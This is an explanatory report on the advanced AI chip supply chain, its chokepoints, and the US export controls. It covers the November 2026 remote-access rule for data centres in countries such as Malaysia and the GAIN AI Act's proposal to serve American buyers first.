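# Export controls, allied access and a solidarity pledge for advanced AI chips

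## What goes into an AI chip, and who can withhold it?

An advanced AI chip is a processor that trains or runs large AI models and is powerful enough to fall under export controls. These controls require a government licence before goods, software or know-how can go to certain places, people or uses. No country makes such a chip alone. American firms design most of them, a Taiwanese firm manufactures them using Japanese chemicals and Dutch machines that contain German mirrors, and South Korean firms supply most of the memory. Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning so few firms or countries control them that losing one stops production.

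The number of chokepoints depends on how they are defined. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, an analysis of the US-led chip alliance of that name, counts more than 50 points in the supply chain where a single region holds over 65% of the world market. Other regions may still be able to produce at those points, and far fewer steps have only one supplier. The time needed to find or build a replacement matters more to a buyer, and it ranges from about a year to well over a decade.

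### Design software and licensed designs

Nvidia's B200, from the company's Blackwell generation, is a useful example. Nvidia is fabless, meaning it designs chips but owns no factory. TrendForce's *AI Compute Demand Drives 44% YoY Growth* (2026) ranks it first among fabless firms by 2025 revenue, ahead of Broadcom. The B200 has 208 billion transistors, too many to lay out by hand, so engineers describe the chip in code and use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn the code into a layout that a factory can print.

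*EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) describes the steps. A synthesis tool maps the code onto standard building blocks. A second tool places the blocks and routes the wires, which takes two or three months. Further tools check timing and power, then test the layout against the factory's rules, which number more than 25,000 at the 3-nanometre generation. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and the German-owned Siemens EDA together hold over 85% of the market for these tools. A single company dominates some of the steps. Synopsys has about 84% of the market for synthesis and over 90% for the timing check. Siemens's Calibre has over 85% of the market for the final rule check, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a clean Calibre result before they manufacture a design.

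A designer who lost one of the three vendors could sometimes move to another, but the team would have to rerun every step after the one where the tool changed. When one chip firm buys another and settles on a single vendor, Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that the dropped vendor's contracts take two to three years to wind down, because teams cannot switch in the middle of a project. A forced switch would probably take about as long where a rival tool exists. A new supplier would need much longer to develop its tools. Mentor Graphics, the largest vendor of the late 1980s, tried to rewrite its entire suite from scratch, shipped it years late in 1992 and never regained first place.

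Designers also license finished blocks, called design IP, instead of creating everything themselves. Nvidia sells the B200 paired with its own Grace processor, which uses cores from Arm, a British firm majority-owned by Japan's SoftBank. Global Market Insights (2026), a market-research vendor whose figures are best read as approximate, puts Arm's share of the design IP market in 2025 at over 40% and the top five firms' combined share at 71%. AI chips depend at least as much on licensed interfaces, the blocks that move data between chips, as on processor cores. According to SemiWiki, Synopsys, Cadence, Alphawave and Rambus gained most from demand for these interfaces in 2024. Replacing a licensed block means verifying again that the chip works, and verification takes up 60% to 70% of design time. A new design cycle at the leading edge takes 12 to 24 months, and changing the processor core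 also requires rewriting software.

### Lithography, optics and chemicals

Lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. The older kind uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light; the most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV), whose shorter wavelength prints finer lines. ASML, in the Netherlands, has effectively the whole EUV market. It sells only about 40 of its most advanced machines a year, at prices from roughly $220 million, according to *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), and its old rivals Nikon and Canon have stopped pursuing EUV.

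The physics helps explain why nobody has followed. Inside the machine, a laser hits tiny droplets of tin, 60,000 times a second in the latest models, and turns them into plasma that gives off EUV light. Almost every material absorbs that light, as ASML's *Our business strategy* explains, so the machine steers it with mirrors of more than 100 precisely engineered layers. Carl Zeiss SMT makes the optics and Trumpf the laser amplifiers, both in Germany. Later models have up to 700,000 components from around 800 suppliers, according to Maremonti's *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026). A competitor would have to rebuild much of that network along with the machine. Sim and colleagues expect this to take years even with heavy state backing, but do not estimate how many. ASML itself is slow to increase output, which heise online's *Lithography systems* attributes largely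 to its reliance on Zeiss and Trumpf.

Chipmaking involves many processes besides lithography. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. Japan also leads in ultra-pure materials, while Merck KGaA and BASF in Germany supply speciality chemicals.

Further upstream, the main suppliers are in different countries. Chinese companies supply almost all the world's gallium and germanium, two semiconducting minerals, and Qatar produces 34% of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling and to prevent contamination, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Replacing these suppliers would require mines and refineries elsewhere. To indicate how long that takes, the Stimson analysis cites Japan's effort to build a rare-earth supply outside China, which has been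 under way for about 15 years.

### Fabrication, memory and packaging

TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the B200 on a process from its 4-nanometre family. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives TSMC 75% of the market for chips made to other firms' designs in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for South Korea's Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, uses a wider definition of the market that includes firms making their own chips, and expects TSMC to have 44% for the year. Both figures understate how much AI chips depend on TSMC, because they mix old and new technology. About 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which compute rather than store, come from Taiwan.

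Chip designers have alternatives to TSMC in principle. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in early 2026, before TSMC. But Counterpoint Research regards Samsung's yield, the proportion of usable chips on each wafer, as the obstacle to winning advanced orders. A designer that switched would have to adapt its chip to the new factory's process, probably losing one to two years, and then find capacity there.

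New factories are slower. TSMC announced its Arizona site in 2020, and six years later one of six planned plants was running. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026) argues that money is only part of the difficulty, because production also needs a dense network of suppliers, which Asia built over decades, and the unwritten knowledge of a small pool of experienced engineers.

Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the B200's processor, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. Three firms make HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and the American firm Micron at 18%. Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein estimates from export statistics that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and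 SK Hynix $7.6 billion, according to Kwon Seo-a (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24.

Samsung had only 15% a year earlier, so an established producer can evidently take over much of a rival's business within about a year. But customers must first test and approve each new product, and problems with data signals delayed approval of SK Hynix's latest generation. Entering the market is harder for an outsider. China's CXMT had reached 10% of the market for ordinary memory by mid-2026 but does not appear among the HBM suppliers.

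Packaging then joins processor and memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC has raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month, and Zeng describes orders spilling over to other companies. This suggests that a buyer could find another source of packaging sooner than another source of fabrication, perhaps within a couple of years, although two of the leading alternatives, ASE and SPIL, are also Taiwanese. Even the first Blackwell wafer produced at TSMC's Arizona plant, in October 2025, had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Server makers then build the packaged chips into racks for a data centre, where the chips continue to rely on Nvidia's software.

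### Dependence in both directions

Each indispensable firm in this chain, including ASML and TSMC, has suppliers and customers that it cannot do without, so the chain is not a ranking with either of them at the top.

ASML is the clearest case. According to the encyclopaedia article *ASML Holding*, Intel agreed in 2012 to invest $4.1 billion in the company, partly to speed up EUV, and ASML announced that it would buy Cymer, a light-source maker in San Diego. The light source of a Dutch EUV machine is largely Californian. ASML's tax report for 2025 shows 19% of its workforce in the United States and 30% of its research staff outside the Netherlands, most of them in American subsidiaries. Nvidia never buys lithography machines, but it could not sell a B200 if TSMC had none. Bruegel observes that US controls on lithography sales to China work only with Dutch cooperation. ASML also needs its buyers.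 It has very few customers at the frontier and uses data from them to improve its machines. China, which buys the older DUV machines, accounted for 33% of its sales in 2025.

TSMC's position is similar. Its largest customers are American firms, and American software produces the layouts it prints. Maremonti notes that Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, and that Chinese exports of germanium to the island fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. In March 2026 the war in Iran halted Qatar's helium production, which affected chip supply chains within weeks.

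A supplier's ownership can also be a misleading guide to which governments can withhold its products. Siemens EDA belongs to a German group, but Siemens acquired it in 2017 by buying the American company Mentor Graphics, and much of its technology is still subject to US law.

### Three ways to lose supply

A government ban is the most visible way to lose supply. New shipments stop when a ministry refuses a licence or writes a rule under which it would. The buyer's existing chips keep working, so the damage grows as they age and competitors move to newer ones.

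A shortage can have the same result with no government involved. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that makers of AI chips had fully booked TSMC's 4-, 5- and 3-nanometre capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Large buyers of memory have also secured supply in advance. *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company has long-term agreements with 14 major customers and earned an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter. North American cloud companies kept placing extra orders for server memory even after settling multi-year contracts, according to Park Ji-eun (2026), also in iNews24. The three big producers had shifted towards advanced lines, which left older memory scarce. A smaller buyer at the back of this queue faces repeated delays and higher prices, with no refusal to appeal against.

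The third danger is that suppliers withdraw support, which can disable products the buyer already has. EDA vendors used to sell permanent licences, so a customer could keep using an old version. Most now sell access for a fixed term, and when the term ends the customer loses the tool and its design team has to stop work almost at once. In May 2025 the US government told the main EDA vendors, including Siemens, to stop supplying China, and lifted the order about six weeks later. Factories would feel a loss of support more slowly. Their lithography machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from the maker's engineers, but a factory might run for some time without them, with falling output.

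### The legal tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its basic tool is the licence, and whether an exporter needs one depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS consults other departments and can approve an application, refuse it or attach conditions. In some cases the rules set a presumption of denial that the applicant has to overcome.

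The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. It applies to individual buyers rather than whole countries, so shipping a component to a listed company may require a licence even if another company in the same city can import it freely.

Two further rules, which people often confuse, extend US control to goods made abroad. Under the first, the de minimis rule, a foreign-made good falls under US rules if controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value, or 10% for a few embargoed destinations. For certain chipmaking equipment, BIS has lowered the threshold to zero, so a single controlled American part can be enough, which is why Cymer's light sources matter legally. There are exemptions for countries that apply comparable controls.

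Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip with no American parts can still be subject to US controls if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools. In 2020 BIS applied the rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and TSMC stopped supplying it. Each version of the rule covers only particular products, destinations or buyers. The Elcano Royal Institute therefore overstates the rule's scope when it describes it as barring sales to China of goods made with even minimal US technology.

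### Total processing performance

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS has to measure them. Its main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip handles. Chips can usually work twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length keeps a maker from changing its score by quoting a different format. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If formats give different scores, the highest counts.

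Nvidia's published speeds often include the gain from "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros and doubles its nominal speed. The US rule excludes this gain, so the 1,979 trillion operations per second that Nvidia advertises for the H100 at 16 bits count as 989.5 trillion.

| Chip | Bit length | Trillion operations per second, without sparsity | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 989.5 | 15,832 |
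| H100 | 8 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| B200 | 8 | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| B200 | 4 | 9,000 | 36,000 |

In October 2023 BIS set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, and it has kept revising the related rules, most recently in November 2026. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times that threshold and the B200's is 7.5 times. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting one large processor into several small ones.

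TPP does not account for memory. Nvidia's H20, a version for the Chinese market, scores 2,368, less than a sixth of the H100's figure, yet it reads from its memory faster than the H100 does. When a chip runs a trained model, the processor often has to wait for data from memory, so the gap between the two chips on this task is much smaller than their TPP implies.

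## How do US rules now decide who may buy AI chips?

Whether a buyer needs a US licence for advanced AI chips now depends on where it will install them, where its parent company has its headquarters and how much of the computing power Chinese companies will use. The last condition is new. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre.

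The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has built up these controls since 7 October 2022, when it began requiring licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the performance thresholds and added more countries. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) then brought more foreign-made goods under US control. In January 2025 BIS introduced checks at chip factories and the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it decided four months later not to enforce. BIS has sometimes loosened the controls too, as in a January 2026 Federal Register rule that lets it approve some chip sales to China case by case if, among other conditions, the buyer screens remote users. The long-term trend is still towards tighter control, "albeit in fits and starts", according to *BIS Issues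 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which means BIS is taking public comments after putting it into force. The text uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term.

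### Renting chips to Chinese companies

BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export law did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese customers could therefore remotely use chips in data centres outside China, even if shipping those chips to them would have required a licence.

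BIS has now closed most of this gap by controlling what the chips are used for. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the site will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including Iran and North Korea, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so it covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company.

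"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly likely, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask. BIS also expects chip exporters, foundries and data centres to check whether anyone in the embargoed countries owns or controls a customer, even indirectly.

The control continues to apply after the chips arrive. Suppose a Spanish data centre buys chips for European customers and two years later rents a large block of them to a Chinese AI company. US export law treats a change of use within a country as a transfer, so the Spanish operator would need a licence even though the chips have not moved. It would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Having the chips inside a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement either, because operators cannot rely on the de minimis thresholds here,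 according to Morrison Foerster.

BIS reviews applications case by case. It has exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show users, on the grounds that they do not pose the same security threat. A Chinese video app can therefore keep using a large overseas cluster to rank clips, but would need a licence to train a chatbot on it.

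### The threshold in chips

Computing power is "significant" above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP scores of the chips concerned. Dividing the threshold by the score of a single chip gives the number of chips that crosses it:

- H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so 758 chips
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3, so 334 chips

Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and five racks, which draw well under one megawatt, are enough to exceed the limit. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, an average of about 200 each. A Chinese customer would therefore exceed the limit by renting a small part of one data centre.

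The limit still allows a buyer to train a large model. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP equals 750,000 trillion operations per second. A cluster running at 40% of this speed would perform just under 10²⁵ operations in a year, roughly the amount of training at which the EU's AI Act of 2024 presumed that a model posed "systemic risk". To train such a model in a month, a company would need about twelve times as many chips, and its supplier would need a licence.

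BIS counts the total across "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by spreading one Chinese customer's chips across four connected buildings. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a Chinese company rents 300 B200s from each of several unconnected operators, none of which crosses the threshold alone. This arrangement would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connecting the sites would probably make them "linked". It would work much better for running a finished model, because each site can serve different users.

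Operators also have to decide how to count several small Chinese customers at the same site. BIS's introduction refers to access for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another, so a cautious operator would count such customers together. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting method to be major subjects of industry comments. It suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

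### Five countries and an American exclusion

The second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up with someone the exporter was not allowed to supply. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

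Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States do not need this licence, but companies that export, re-export or transfer the chips to them must report to BIS. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exclusion removes only the country licence, so an American cloud company in Singapore still comes under the data-centre control if it gives Chinese companies more than the permitted computing power.

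There is a reasonable security argument for treating American buyers differently, because US authorities can demand records from a parent company in California and prosecute it if its foreign subsidiary diverts chips. That is much harder with a company whose owners and assets are all in Malaysia. But this argument does not require dividing buyers entirely by nationality. A Japanese or French cloud company could agree to the same reports and also to inspections, yet in these five countries it needs a licence for every purchase. The exclusion therefore gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over both allied and local competitors.

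### Chips made to order

A company can also obtain AI chips by designing its own and paying a contract chipmaker (a foundry), such as TSMC, to manufacture them. The foundry may not know what a chip is for or who is really behind the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips. Unless they can overcome that presumption, they need a licence for these chips wherever an AI chip would require one.

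They originally had three ways to do so, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) restated in an April amendment. The chip's designer could be on a list approved by the US government, an approved packaging company could handle the chip, or the designer could count as "authorized" by meeting set criteria. The November rule closes some of these routes to designers if they or their ultimate parent are located in a country where AI chips need a licence. BIS wants more oversight of companies from these countries that have advanced chips made elsewhere.

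The five newly licensed countries are among them. A Singaporean start-up with an advanced processor and no Chinese customers may now find it harder than a competitor in Germany to have its chip made at TSMC. The start-up could apply for approval, but that takes time, and a fully booked foundry has little reason to reserve capacity for a small customer.

### Deadlines and penalties

A data centre that was providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS warns that operators without one will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to most operators because, even if their existing chips keep running, they would be unable to buy the next generation. Morrison Foerster describes a separate 30-day clause that protects some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect.

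The public can comment until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the 90-day deadline. BIS is unlikely to answer the comments and revise the rule in those four weeks, so operators will probably have to apply under the present text, including the parts they are asking BIS to change.

If a country tolerates evasion of the rule, BIS says it will consider restricting imports from that country, requiring new chip licences or downgrading the country's status in the US export control system. BIS could also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

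BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document, including its controls on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, so Nvidia's chips remain subject to US rules even where a buyer currently needs no licence.

### Three buyers

If three cloud companies each wanted to buy 2,000 B200s, each order would have a combined TPP of 72 million, six times the threshold.

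The first company is American and is building a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. It needs no licence to import the chips, and its supplier files the reports. It can rent all 2,000 to Malaysian banks, Japanese carmakers or American AI companies. But if it rents 400 to a Chinese AI laboratory, those chips total 14.4 million TPP, and it needs a licence, as any other company would.

The second company is Malaysian and is building next door. It needs a licence before the chips can be shipped, even if all its customers are Malaysian hospitals. If it also plans to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS must assess that use too. If it has been renting 400 older B200s to a Chinese laboratory since the summer, it must obtain a licence for that business by 17 February or risk losing future supplies.

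Meanwhile, its American neighbour can promise customers a delivery date without waiting for BIS. The Malaysian company might respond by renting space to an American company. According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion covers shipments whose ultimate recipient or end user is an American company, which suggests that an American tenant could keep its chips in a Malaysian building without a licence. The Malaysian company would collect rent, but the tenant would control the computing power and sell it.

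The third company is French and is building near Paris. France is not on the list, so the company can import the chips and rent them to European customers without a licence. It can also rent up to 333 of its B200s to Chinese companies, but it needs a licence for any more, so it has to find out who owns its customers before it signs large contracts.

However, if the French company opened a second site in Singapore, it would need a licence for the chips it sent there. It would be in the same position as the Malaysian company, despite France's alliance with the United States.

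### BIS's reasons and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that remote access to chips lets companies from embargoed countries get round controls on shipping them. It says advanced models trained or run on rented chips could help develop weapons of mass destruction and support cyber-espionage and sabotage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Its separate press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), makes the same case and adds that the government still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

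This reasoning is strongest for the data-centre control. A model trained on rented chips in Johor is as capable as one trained on the same chips in Shanghai, so it made little sense to restrict only the second. The country licences rest on a different claim, that chips physically disappear from these five countries more often than from others. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

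Some of the criticism concerns how the government made the rule. According to the press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, although BIS has the licensing officers and technical staff who must now apply it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan. The government also used a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice and comment before the rule took effect (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A long consultation would have given Chinese companies months to sign contracts and suppliers months to ship, but without any consultation, the companies affected had no formal opportunity to point out problems with the threshold or the definition of linked sites.

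The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier data-centre projects for Chinese customers "significant but contestable", and advises companies to reassess their enforcement risk. BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014 supported the view that renting out computing power was legal. If BIS now maintains that some of those projects already broke the rules, companies could be penalised for conduct that they had good reason to think was allowed. Wiley, another law firm, takes the more moderate view that the new rule narrows BIS's earlier position considerably without overturning it.

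Malaysia's government has asked mainly for clarity. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, wants Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how it treats data-centre services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The treatment of these services matters most to operators that rent space or computing power to an intermediary that resells it. The rule covers "indirect" access, so these operators may have to check several layers of customers. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a similar call for guidance, and for support for companies that have to apply for licences.

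AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Johari told data centres to follow the rule before he had received the answers. He gave that instruction on 18 November, a day before the rule took effect. The government also planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Such quick compliance is understandable because Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and BIS has threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion.

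### The effect on business so far

Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, a total of RM123.5 billion, or about US$30 billion. Much of the planned capacity depends on Chinese demand. Three days before BIS released the rule, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that, according to banking executives, about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped. Those delays reflect the smuggling investigation and the expectation of new controls. Some deals may restart now that banks can see which customers are affected.

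Share prices fell when the rule came out. Shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell as much as 19.35% during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), citing The Edge Malaysia. A fall within one day is weak evidence of lasting damage.

A week later, Mustaffa found investors in Johor cautious but still interested. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy there, said investors had become more selective, and that projects could struggle to find funding if they relied heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply. A source in Shanghai who used to manage a data-centre project in Malaysia was more pessimistic and said that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen".

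That estimate comes from one anonymous source, who also said that operators sometimes reserve far more electricity than they are sure to need, because securing a price early can be worth more than the penalty for not using the power. Some of the signed capacity might therefore never have been built under any rules. Industry sources told Mustaffa that data centres with established customers and a wider range of services would be less affected. Some of these data centres host social media and e-commerce, which the exemption for recommender systems partly protects.

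BIS had not amended the rule by 5 December. On 1 December, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that his government would accept American conditions on American companies but not on others. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had already told President Trump this at a meeting in Manila. Under the condition he described, chips that American companies produce in Malaysia could be exported only to the United States. Malaysia would refuse any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets.

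This condition is separate from the November rule, which restricts the chips Malaysia imports and the computing power its data centres rent out. BIS's summary of the rule contains no requirement to send Malaysian-made chips to the United States, and Anwar presented the condition as the current state of negotiations. He told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

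## Should domestic buyers be served first?

Export controls determine which foreign buyers may have advanced AI chips, but during a shortage they mostly leave sellers to decide who waits. In 2025 a group of US senators proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, which would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. Congress has not passed it, but BIS added a similar condition to its rules in January 2026.

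### What a seller would have to certify

The most developed text is the U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill of 6 November 2025. Three Republicans (Jim Banks, Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick) and three Democrats (Elizabeth Warren, Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons) sponsored it. The bill covers only sales to "countries of concern" (about two dozen, including China, Hong Kong and Macau) and to companies headquartered there. A sale to a Japanese or French company would need no certificate. The American Action Forum, a think tank opposed to the bill, therefore overstates its scope in *The GAIN AI Act in Context* by describing a domestic quota that US chipmakers must meet before exporting.

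The bill covers chips designed or marketed for data centres, including some well below BIS's main TPP threshold. Fast memory alone can be enough, so Nvidia's H20 would be covered. A company applying for a licence to sell such a chip to a country of concern would have to certify that it:

- gave American buyers a right of first refusal
- has no backlog of American orders for that chip, or for a comparable one that depends on similar production or supply
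- cannot reasonably foresee that the sale will cause a backlog, or reduce production capacity for American buyers, in the next 12 months
- is not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms

BIS would have to refuse any application without the certificate.

Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H20s to a Chinese internet company. Under the bill, it would first have to publish a notice and wait at least 15 business days for American buyers to come forward. Those buyers could ask for all or some of the chips, and would then have 15 business days to take "material steps" towards buying them. Nvidia could apply for its licence after three weeks if no American buyer came forward, or after about six if one did and then dropped out. The notice would not have to reveal the Chinese customer's name, the price or the delivery dates. If several American companies wanted the same chips, Nvidia would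 choose among them, because the bill would forbid officials to do so.

The backlog condition is much stricter than the right of first refusal. On a literal reading, a single documented American order that Nvidia could not fill in normal time would block the sale. Orders for comparable products also count, and TSMC makes both the B200 and Nvidia's older data-centre chips on 4-nanometre-family processes. A late delivery of B200s to Texas could therefore stop a sale of H20s that no American wanted. But the bill measures lateness against "commercially standard" delivery times. If every customer has to wait a year, a seller could argue that a year is standard and that it has no backlog. BIS would have had to settle this in its regulations.

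The bill would also exempt "trusted" American companies from the licences they now need to send chips to countries outside the group of concern, provided they kept ownership and control of the chips. Companies would also have to pass annual audits, keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and have no more than 10% of their ownership in countries of concern. For a cloud company building data centres around the world, this exemption could be worth more than priority in buying chips.

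### From amendment to regulation

Banks and Warren had proposed a broader version two months earlier as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), as printed in the Congressional Record, would have required licences for chip exports to most countries outside three groups that include the main US allies, although the certificate still applied only to embargoed countries and a few others close to them. The amendment also provided for an online portal where American buyers could see the price and quantity of each proposed sale and combine small requests until they matched the full amount on offer, which would have been useful to start-ups and universities. The November bill drops the portal and leaves the procedure to BIS.

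In October 2025, the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass its defence bill, which included a version of the Act. The vote was on the whole bill rather than the Act itself, which was in a package of amendments that party managers considered uncontroversial, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House had a companion bill to the Act but left the measure out of its own defence bill.

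By then it was controversial. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reports that Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported it, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. The White House also opposed it, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Negotiators from the two chambers kept it out of the final defence bill in December, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called a "massive lobbying win" for Nvidia. The separate Senate bill was still with the Banking Committee in September 2026.

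Six weeks after that defeat, part of the idea became law by another route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for sales to China of the Nvidia H200, which is one generation older than the B200, and of similar chips. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, or divert factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users. Shipments to China and Macau are also capped at 50% of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States, measured in total TPP, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). If Nvidia had delivered 100,000 H200s to American data centres, it could send up to 50,000 to China, a third of the combined total.

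The BIS rule requires no public notice and gives American buyers no right of first refusal, so a buyer that has not already come forward gets no chance to buy the chips first. It also counts only orders for use inside the United States, whereas the GAIN AI Act would give priority to "United States persons", which could include an American cloud company ordering chips for use in Malaysia.

In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, Banks's office maintains that the rule incorporated the Act's "core principles". The AI OVERWATCH Act is the senator's next bill and is meant to write the January controls into statute. His office announced it in July 2026 as part of the Senate's new defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it and two other chip bills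 to the final defence package. It would bar sales of chips of the B200's class to China for at least 18 months. Congress is now close to a plain ban on those sales, which would apply regardless of the length of the American queue.

### Is there a shortage, and do sales to China cause it?

The sponsors mainly argue that Americans wait many months for chips while sellers use scarce production capacity to supply rivals. There is good evidence of past delays. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked out for about 12 months in late 2024, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that the supply of AI chips had lagged behind demand for three years, and that late Nvidia deliveries in 2024 were a key reason one cloud provider lowered its expected AI revenue for 2025. The OECD's *Competition in Artificial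 Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) cites both findings.

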